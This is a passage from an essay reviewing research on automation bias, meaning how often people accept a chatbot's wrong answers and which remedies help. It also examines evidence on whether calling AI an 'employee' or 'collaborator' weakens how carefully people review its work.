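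Teachers can also have students correct the AI's work as an exercise, as the Mollicks proposed in *Assigning AI*. Simply telling students to check the output may not do much. In a trial with 42 undergraduates, students told to verify the AI's output found it about as credible as students who used it freely, while those who had to answer first found it less credible. Finding the output less credible doesn't necessarily mean that students catch more of its mistakes.

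*Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a small study of children, suggests what correcting an AI might require. Twelve children aged eight to ten played a biology game in which an AI character made partly wrong suggestions. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the suggestion, three looked for evidence, five questioned it, and two didn't complete a choice. Of the five who questioned it, three identified what was wrong with the idea, one pointed to evidence in the game, and one simply disagreed.

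The AI's manner may have affected how the children checked it. All four children who used a friendly, partner-like character questioned it directly, while those who used a plainer, tool-like one were more likely to look for evidence. With so few children, this difference could easily be due to chance.

These children were about as inexperienced as students get, and most still didn't just accept what the AI told them. But the game made checking unusually easy. Each child read a card about the topic and formed a view before seeing the AI's suggestion. The clues stayed on the screen, and the child could choose "question" or "seek evidence" as well as "accept". A child doing homework with an ordinary chatbot would need a teacher or parent to provide most of this support.

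## Can the person in charge catch the AI's mistakes?

People who work with AI catch some of its mistakes, but they miss many that they could have caught. In three experiments from January 2026, when people consulted a chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer about three times in four. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, and people do better with feedback or with the source in front of them. But most participants didn't provide the "crucial oversight" that Mollick asks for in his second rule.

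### Automation bias before chatbots

Researchers first studied automation bias in settings like cockpits, where computers were taking over more of the monitoring. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with fellow psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes two kinds of error. An error of commission means following a computer's wrong instruction, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. An error of omission means missing a problem because the computer didn't point it out.

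The student who copied a made-up reference into her footnote committed an error of commission. Suppose she asks a chatbot to list the risky clauses in her lease, and it leaves out a penalty for moving out early. If she signs without noticing the penalty, she commits an error of omission. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew a simulated plane, following a target with a joystick while they watched a map and some gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed a response. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

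They obeyed even though the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid wasn't. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. So people may follow a machine when it is wrong even if they don't think it is infallible. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

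People miss a machine's mistakes partly because their attention is limited. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do in most office work. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

The review also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka and Mosier had a slightly more hopeful result. Training people about the bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission, because people can learn to check the instructions they get but still not notice when one is missing. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

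Checking an AI's work also takes more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of evidence for governments, notes that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. Someone can accept a chatbot's summary of a 40-page contract in seconds, but to check it properly she would have to read the contract, which is the work she was trying to avoid.

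Each right answer from an AI makes checking the next one seem less worthwhile. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy those suggestions caused.

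Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, predates ChatGPT and links this older research to Mollick's. A better AI can lead recruiters to worse decisions. Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 applicants correctly, and a recruiter who doesn't trust it catches 12 of its 20 mistakes without adding any of her own. Together they get 92 right. If her firm then buys an AI that gets 88 right and she stops checking, the total falls to 88. But if the new AI gets 95 right, the total rises to 95 even though she doesn't check it.

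### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when a chatbot is wrong. They work at Wharton, as Mollick does, but their experiments didn't test his advice. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for one step but keeps reasoning about the problem.

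Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

Most participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to the puzzles and could use it or ignore it. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. Because they controlled when the chatbot was wrong, they could measure how its mistakes affected people's answers.

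The first experiment compared 238 people who had access to the chatbot with 121 who didn't. People with access opened it on just over half of the puzzles. After opening it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Access raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't clearly less confident.

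The 79.8% figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and presumably many of them gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot. Of every 100 people who consulted the chatbot and were given a wrong answer, about 80 repeated it. If those 100 people were as good at puzzles as everyone else, about 54 would have been wrong anyway. On that estimate, the chatbot caused about 26 extra mistakes for every 100 wrong answers it gave, which is still a lot.

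Repeating the chatbot's wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone surrendered. Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answers people gave, so someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, people with the timer got 32.6% of puzzles right, compared with 46.9% for people without the timer. Among those with the timer, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct advice therefore more than made up for the lost time. The timer made people less accurate, but it didn't detectably change how well they told good advice from bad.

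The third experiment, with 450 people, was more encouraging. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

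When Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who enjoy thinking hard or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

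Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments cleanly demonstrate cognitive surrender but don't fully describe how people use AI. Few chatbots are wrong half the time, and few people would keep using one that was.

### How often does the AI have to be right?

The first experiment's results can also be used to estimate when a fallible chatbot helps. In round numbers, people got 46% of the puzzles right without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of puzzles that the AI gets right, and people behave the same way whatever *p* is, their expected score is:

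71*p* + 31(1 − *p*) = 31 + 40*p*

That equals 46 when *p* is 15/40, or 37.5%. So the AI would help people on average even if it were wrong more often than right, because people gain 25 points when it is right and lose only 15 when it is wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would score 67%, which is above their own 46% but well below the AI's 90%.

Most of the gap between 67% and 90% comes from people not asking the AI, rather than from people missing its mistakes. The averages cover every puzzle on which the chatbot was available, including nearly half on which nobody opened it. If people opened it every time and still followed 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, they would score about 85% with an AI that is right 90% of the time. They would lose nearly seven points by rejecting right answers and gain at most two by correcting wrong ones, so on these puzzles they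 would do better still by accepting every answer.

The calculation assumes that behaviour stays the same, which is probably false. If an AI were right 90% of the time, people would probably use it more often and, according to Dell'Acqua, check it less. The calculation also assumes that the AI's mistakes would still be the tempting ones, and that all mistakes are equally bad. Someone who uses an AI to calculate drug doses can't offset one fatal error with several slightly better doses.

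The table repeats the calculation with unrounded figures and adds the third experiment.

| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | AI must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Incentives and feedback made people more accurate in every column, but they also made a bad AI more costly. A wrong chatbot left these people 19 points below their own unaided score, compared with 12 points for the group without incentives and feedback. They had more to lose because they were better at the puzzles. (The unaided scores in the third experiment come from just one puzzle per person, so the thresholds are rough.)

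Nave said in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". The chatbot failed that standard in all three rows. But Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be rational when the AI is more accurate than the person. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time on these puzzles would meet that condition.

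### Do experts and paid reviewers do better?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

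The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates automation bias with an experiment on 2,784 online workers. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked the workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. All the workers had to mark any figure they thought was wrong, and half also had to type in the right one.

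The extra typing made people reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones. The Safety Report cites this result. But people who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66%. The experiment shows that the effort of correcting an error affects how people review AI output. It doesn't show how much the AI misled them, because no group worked without suggestions.

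People's attitudes to AI had a clearer effect. Workers sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the workers answered the survey about attitudes, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

The kind of mistake mattered even more. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the accounting rules to spot, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Chatbots now make few clerical errors, so their remaining mistakes are probably more like the ones these workers usually missed.

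Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven, so trust may take more than three answers to build or lose. Offering the top 10% a bonus of 75 pence didn't improve people's performance either. Beck and colleagues think people may already have been trying their best.

Doctors have expertise and a professional reason to care. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

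Doctors given faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors given error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These scores cover all six cases, but the faulty recommendations had errors in only three. If doctors did no worse on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial had no doctors without the training, so the training may have helped, but not enough. It also had no doctors working without AI, so we can't tell whether faulty advice left the doctors worse off than no advice. A doctor with a real patient could also order a test or ask a colleague. Still, these doctors and Dratsch's radiologists were doing tasks close to their own work, so boredom among online workers can't fully explain automation bias.

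### Sources work better than explanations

The easiest remedy is a general warning, but it does little. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students took its advice on diagnoses. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, as it helped them catch errors in three kinds of task.

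Warning people to check an AI's answers doesn't make checking any easier. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make it easier. They asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI.

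| What people could see | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 9% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 16% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 41% | about 2% | 80.8% |

The shares caught and rejected are estimates from the paper's averages for accuracy and acceptance. Someone who accepts every answer still gets 70%, so overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors people miss. The differences in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, but people with AI explanations clearly caught fewer errors than either other group.

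If 30 of 100 answers were wrong, people given passages would catch about 24 of the errors, and people given AI explanations would catch about 12. Using the passages would take roughly 13 minutes longer, or about a minute for each extra error caught, which seems worthwhile for most work. However, people given passages would also reject about 11 of the 70 right answers. For answers that were lists or summaries, the full article seemed to work best, probably because three passages can leave out something important.

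The comparison put AI explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped. Participants given passages or explanations also couldn't open the article, although users of a chatbot that links to its sources usually can.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations that argue both for and against an AI's answer in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high school graduates an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. With an explanation in favour of the answer, they accepted 75% of the right ones and about 58%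 of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones.

So arguments on both sides were the only kind of help that clearly moved people in the right direction on both counts, though not far. People who saw them judged correctly 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answers and 50% for guessing. Each group had only 25 people. Users can try this themselves by asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer, though they have to read twice as much and may still not know which side is right.

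### Feedback

Feedback is the best-supported remedy for people who can't look up the answer. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback combined with payment for right answers more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong ones. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus alone made no clear difference, which suggests that feedback contributed more than payment to the improvement. But the two studies used different tasks and bonuses, and 20 cents for every right answer may motivate people more than a small chance of being in the top 10%.

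People also adjust to an AI's record less than they should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that made one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts to draw a diagram. People then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. If it worked as well as in the demonstration, a try was worth 45 cents after one mistake and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27 cents and 21 cents, a drop of 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20.

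They also didn't react much more strongly to mistakes on easy diagrams than on hard ones, although failing at an easy task is a warning that the frontier is jagged.

Feedback costs money because someone has to know the right answer, and a manager who uses AI to screen job applicants may never learn which of the people she rejected were good. An organisation could create its own feedback by mixing a few answers it has already checked, some of them wrong, into each reviewer's work, then telling them which errors they missed. Shaw and Nave did something similar, but their experiment was a short session of puzzles, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts for months.

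### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In the interview with Dolan, Shaw advised people to form their own answers first and then use AI to challenge or refine them, at least where they want to protect their skills or critical thinking. Mollick gives much the same advice about writing. The advice makes sense as a defence against automation bias, since someone who already has an answer will notice when the AI's is different. But Shaw and Nave didn't test it, and trials of it in education have had mixed results.

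How well a person can catch an AI's mistakes by answering first probably depends on how good she is at the task. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a user who gets 46 right alone answers each question before seeing the AI's answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will be right on about five of the ten questions the AI gets wrong, and wrong on about 49 of the questions it gets right. She therefore has at least 54 disagreements to look into, and she is right in only about five of them.

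An expert who gets 90 right alone will be right on nine of the AI's ten mistakes and wrong on nine of the questions it gets right, so the AI will be wrong in about half of their roughly 18 disagreements. Deciding first therefore helps experts catch mistakes, but it mostly gives beginners false alarms.

Human oversight also fails when the person and the AI make the same mistake. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, someone who wrongly decides that the ball costs 10 cents will feel more confident when the chatbot agrees.

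The main drawback is having to do the work twice. A lawyer who drafts a whole contract before asking for the AI's version saves no time. She can get some of the benefit with less work by listing the five clauses the contract must contain, then checking the AI's draft against the list. Unlike most of the remedies, this one would also help her catch omissions, because she has a list of what should be there.

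### Routine checking

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say they double-check. Pyae suggests that checking has become routine for these users, separate from how much they trust the chatbot.

If checking is a habit, that is good news, because people don't have to feel suspicious at the right moment to do it. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of what they do. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Both findings could be right if trusting people check as often as others but less thoroughly, or if people report more checking than they do.

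People can also check an AI's answer and still miss its errors. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, trying to verify it, and succeeding, and they found that most studies measure only whether people relied on the answer in the end. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people's only task was to check, and they still missed more than two-thirds of the errors that they had to understand the rules to catch. A checking routine is most likely to work if it specifies what to compare with what, such as every figure in a summary with the original table.

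As AI improves, routine checking takes more time for each error caught. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants with passages spent 33 seconds per answer and caught about 81% of errors. At that rate, catching one error takes a little over two minutes of checking if 30% of answers are wrong, but more than an hour if only 1% are. It would take even longer if people became less alert after hundreds of correct answers, as the aviation research suggests they would. An hour is worth spending to catch a wrong drug dose, but few people would spend it to catch a mistake in the minutes of a meeting.

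## Does calling AI a collaborator make people check it less?

How carefully people check a document may also depend on who they think wrote it. In an experiment from January 2026, telling managers that an AI "employee" had drafted a document made no clear difference overall to how well they found its errors. But managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts did worse. The experiment didn't test the word "collaborator", which is weaker than "employee", and the difference matters for Mollick's advice.

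### Alex and ALEX-3

Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, came across the practice at a conference. According to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), two human resources executives there said that treating AI agents like real employees increased productivity. (Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each one.)

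Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. About 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

About a week later, the managers who came back had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told another group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The analysis covered 813 managers.

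Across the whole sample, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The table shows the results with managers split by type of firm. The changes are in percentage points and compare the "AI employee" label with the "AI tool" label.

| Outcome | "AI tool" label, firms with AI on the chart | Change with "AI employee", same firms | Change with "AI employee", other firms |
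|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy | 44% | −7 | +2 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | −7 | +2 |
| Asked for another reviewer, at a possible cost | 50% | +22 | −3 |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 | +1 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 | +2 |

Review accuracy combines recall, the share of the errors that a manager found, with precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors:

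accuracy = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager who flags ten passages in documents with 20 errors, and is right about seven, has a precision of 70%, a recall of 35% and an accuracy score of about 47%. In firms with AI on the org chart, calling the AI an employee lowered the average score from 44% to about 37%, a fall of roughly 16%. With that label, managers found about six of every 20 errors instead of a little over seven. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same 16%, from the July 2026 version of the paper. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, puts the fall in errors caught at 18%.

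### How much weight can the result bear?

The drop appeared only in the firms with AI on the chart, though O'Donnell's article for MIT Technology Review describes it as if it applied to the managers in general. If those firms supplied the same share of the final sample as of the survey, they account for about 190 managers, or about 60 for each label. Estimates from groups that small are rough. The employee label changed accuracy by about 8 points more in these firms than in the others, but anything from 1 to 16 points would fit the data.

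Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists the outcomes the team planned to measure but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the team planned this comparison.

There are still reasons to take the result seriously. It makes sense that a manager would respond to the phrase "AI employee" only if her firm has AI employees. Several outcomes also moved together, and Wiles and colleagues didn't find the same pattern when they split managers by industry, company size or their own use of AI. But firms weren't randomly assigned to put AI on the chart. Those that did tended to be larger and have more junior managers, so the chart may not be what made the managers susceptible.

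### Kicking it down the road

The requests for another reviewer look like attempts to avoid responsibility. Wiles told HRD that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road", and O'Donnell points out that extra reviews defeat the purpose of using an agent to save time.

But managers in the experiment earned money for requesting a second review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost money for requesting one if they had found most of them. On average they had found well under half, so asking was usually the right decision. In firms with AI on the chart, the employee label made managers' requests better match how well they had done. They checked less well, but were more likely to get help when they needed it. A real firm would still have to pay for the second review, and the second reviewer might also assume that checking was someone else's job.

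The shift in responsibility is more worrying, although the evidence that it was larger in these firms than in others is only marginally significant. Wiles compared it to naming a spreadsheet Steve, after which "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager in the research works at a firm with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

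### Why "employee" is stronger than "collaborator"

The two descriptions differed in more than what they called the AI. Managers in the tool group read that "you used an AI tool" and that they had only recently started using it. Managers in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents, had been on their team for six months and handled such work like their other team members. The AI employee group therefore had reasons besides the label to check less carefully, since ALEX-3 had a longer record and the draft was presented as someone else's work.

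Someone who follows Mollick's advice is usually closer to the tool group. The charity director co-wrote her grant proposal with a chatbot, a paragraph at a time. She contributed her own sentences and would have to defend the proposal. Wiles made a similar distinction when she told HRD that she would probably read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it, because it has her name at the bottom.

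"Employee" also implies that an organisation has chosen the worker and given it a job. HRD reports that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad worker. A collaborator may just be someone you work with, and the word suggests that you are doing some of the work too.

This evidence counts more against Mollick's own comparisons of AI to an intern and a coworker than against the word "collaborator", because interns and coworkers are employees. If the director asks her patient new coworker for a complete proposal and then approves it, she is in much the same position as the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's budgets. The experiment is mainly a reason to be wary of working that way.

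### Teammates, toddlers and executives

"Teammate" is closer to "collaborator", and *What's in a Name?* (2026), a paper in *Human Factors*, tested its effect. In one experiment, 505 students read about an AI joining their team as either a "teammate" or a "tool". Those who read "teammate" attributed more of a mind to the AI, meaning both the ability to plan and act and the capacity for feelings. Students who attributed more of a mind to the AI also tended to find it more useful and trust it more.

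Calling the AI a "teammate" also made it seem less useful and harder to interact with, and made students less keen to work with it, once the researchers had controlled for the effect of seeing a mind in the AI. On two of these measures, that effect offset the label's direct effect, leaving no clear overall difference between the labels. In another of the paper's experiments, with 485 students, "teammate" had only a slight effect compared with "support".

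In the same paper's survey of 751 employees who used AI at least weekly, those who already thought of their AI as a teammate were more accepting of it. The idea may work better when people arrive at it themselves than when a manager announces it, or people who like an AI may just be more willing to call it a teammate. But accepting an AI is different from failing to check it, and the students had no AI output to check.

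In an older study, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 260 people planned a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. The researchers compared the chatbot to figures that varied in warmth and competence, such as a toddler, who is warm but not very competent, or a shrewd executive, who is competent but cold. The chatbot was really a person typing, who didn't know which comparison each participant had been given.

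People rated the chatbot as easier to use, and were more willing to use it again and cooperate with it, when its description suggested low competence. Khadpe and colleagues think people judged it against their expectations, so they were pleasantly surprised when a chatbot described as a "toddler" could plan a trip. People also talked longer to a chatbot with a warm description and were more willing to cooperate with it. In a further study, though, people were more drawn to try systems that sounded competent. A company therefore has a reason to oversell its AI to new customers, even if they end up liking it less.

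If this holds for current chatbots, Mollick's comparison of AI to an intern was a good way to keep people from giving up on it, because people don't expect much from an intern. Comparing it to a coworker raises expectations, so the same mistake should be more disappointing. But disappointed users might check the next answer more carefully or stop using the chatbot, and the study doesn't show which.

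Some evidence also suggests that human-sounding language makes little difference to trust. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 954 people read about fictitious AI systems in either human-like or plain terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms, and the kind of product seemed to matter more. This fits the managers' experiment, which also found no average effect, although what people say about trust doesn't always match how they use a system.

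How much of the job an AI appears to take may matter more than whether it sounds human. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, reports that early acceptance often peaks when people and AI share responsibility, and that it falls when the AI seems to be doing too much of the job. This suggests that people would accept a collaborator more readily than a replacement, but it doesn't show which they would check more carefully.

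### Can software answer for a mistake?

Critics often object that "collaborator" is the wrong word for software. If two colleagues write a report and one invents a figure, the other can ask her to explain and correct it, and can refuse to work with her again. A chatbot may apologise, but it has no job or reputation to lose, and it may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

Matthew Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors at Boston Consulting Group, told Fortune (2026) that AI "can't be hired or fired", so a person has to be responsible for the process. He was criticising firms that treat AI as staff, not Mollick in particular.

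Some philosophers go further and argue that trusting a machine is irrational. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* summarises their reasons. Depending on the version of the argument, trust makes sense only if the other party has goodwill towards you, treats your interests as its own, or can respond to moral reasons. Machines do none of this, so these philosophers would assess how reliable a machine is and reserve trust for the people who build and deploy it. Mark Coeckelbergh disagrees. He thinks people already rely on trust before they reason about it, and he sees no problem in extending it to machines.

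Requiring collaborators to share goals and be punishable seems too strict. Two rival companies can collaborate on a technical standard while each hopes to put the other out of business, and an anonymous volunteer who helps write an online encyclopaedia is unlikely to be punished for mistakes. So a chatbot can be a collaborator in a loose sense. The objection about responsibility is stronger because it has practical consequences. If a manager assigns ALEX-3 27% of the responsibility instead of 19%, the extra eight percentage points go to a system that can't bear responsibility.

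Other people may assign responsibility differently from the manager. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can make the employee look mainly responsible for an error, even when the system caused much of it. Both findings could be true if managers judge themselves more leniently than others judge them. A manager might then feel less responsible for ALEX-3's budget and still get most of the blame for it.

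Calling AI a "tool" may help people remember who is responsible, but the evidence is weak. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reports that designers and developers associated the word with keeping the final decision for themselves. One engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." But they may have called AI a tool because they were already making the final decisions themselves.

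Wiles's remedy applies whatever a firm calls its AI. She told HRD that "every agent is owned by a person" who answers for its mistakes. Her paper also recommends that firms set minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions. Mollick's second rule makes the user responsible for overseeing the AI, but it doesn't specify who oversees an AI that several people use. A firm with an AI like Kevin on its organisation chart would need to name that person.

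### Who benefits from the word?

"Collaborator" is also a flattering name for a product. O'Donnell notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released tools for managing teams of agents since April 2026, and that the companies advertise many of them as digital colleagues. He says calling an AI an employee is a "branding exercise" that doesn't make it any better suited to the work. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told him that marketing agents as replacements for people is "a losing proposition" and that AI should improve what people can do. Mollick's idea of co-intelligence is mostly consistent with Acemoglu's view, though Mollick uses some of the same vocabulary as the advertisements.

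Kropp told Fortune that managers hoped to make AI more acceptable by giving it human traits, but the evidence doesn't show that this works. In the experiment, the employee label didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI tools or to spend time learning to use them. However, about 90% of the managers already wanted to adopt the tools, so the label had little room to increase their interest. An experiment with reluctant employees would be a better test.

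Scholarly reviews of *Co-Intelligence* have been mostly favourable but have raised related concerns. Sakar and Nayak (2026), in *Co-Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Human Work and Learning*, praise the book as balanced but say it mentions power, data ownership and corporate concentration without developing them. Comparing AI to a coworker makes this gap easier to miss, because a coworker doesn't usually belong to another company that can change how she behaves overnight.

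Armstrong (2025), writing in *Book Review* from the Baltic Defence College, which trains military officers, tries to balance Mollick's optimism with concerns about safety, equity and sustainability. She finds his advice to experiment hard to reconcile with high-stakes settings. Her objection is more to his first rule, to try AI on everything, than to the word "collaborator", because an officer who follows that rule will eventually use AI where a mistake is dangerous. She still considers the book valuable and lists its emphasis on human oversight among its strengths.

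### One adviser for everyone

Christina Hendricks, the University of British Columbia blogger who questioned how alien AI's perspective really is, also worries that people who rely on Mollick's "thinking companion" to reflect on their views may not take the time to ask people from different backgrounds. In *AI & Relationships*, she accepts that people are biased too, but someone who knows that her friends are biased can turn to people unlike them.

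For example, if five members of a hiring committee each ask the same chatbot about a candidate, they may all come back with the same concern and take their agreement as confirmation, whereas talking to five different colleagues might have raised five different concerns. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 produced ideas that were more alike than those of consultants who worked without it, which gives this worry some support.

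But this would happen whether people called the chatbot a collaborator or a tool. The word "collaborator" matters only if it encourages people to use AI in place of a colleague. That is plausible. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it, so a manager could easily conclude that the second person was unnecessary. Mollick's later rule of thumb, "think first, write first, meet first", partly addresses this, because people who meet first will have heard other views before they ask the AI.

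People may also be less willing than Hendricks fears to accept a chatbot in place of a colleague. She describes a study in which students changed their opinions of feedback, including how genuine and useful they found it, after learning that AI had written it. The researchers concluded that students strongly preferred guidance from people. That preference might keep them from listening only to AI, but could also lead them to ignore good feedback.

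### Is "tool" any better?

Mollick defends treating AI like a person mainly by arguing that people get better results when they write prompts that way. Someone can brief a chatbot as she would a coworker and still check its work as she would check software. None of the labelling experiments tested whether people prompt better when they think of AI as a person, so they aren't evidence for or against this defence.

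He could also reply that the word "tool" is misleading, since few people recheck a calculator. But Wiles and colleagues expected managers to check a tool's output because they would treat it as their own work. Their results support this in firms that had AI on the organization chart. In the other firms, labeling the AI an employee made no clear difference.

Even so, managers who thought they had used a tool found only about 41% of the errors. They had 20 minutes for five documents, so some of the errors they missed were probably in documents they never reached. The largest effect of the label was about seven percentage points, small compared with the 59% of errors that the tool group missed. Changing the label wouldn't help much when a manager has too little time to check.

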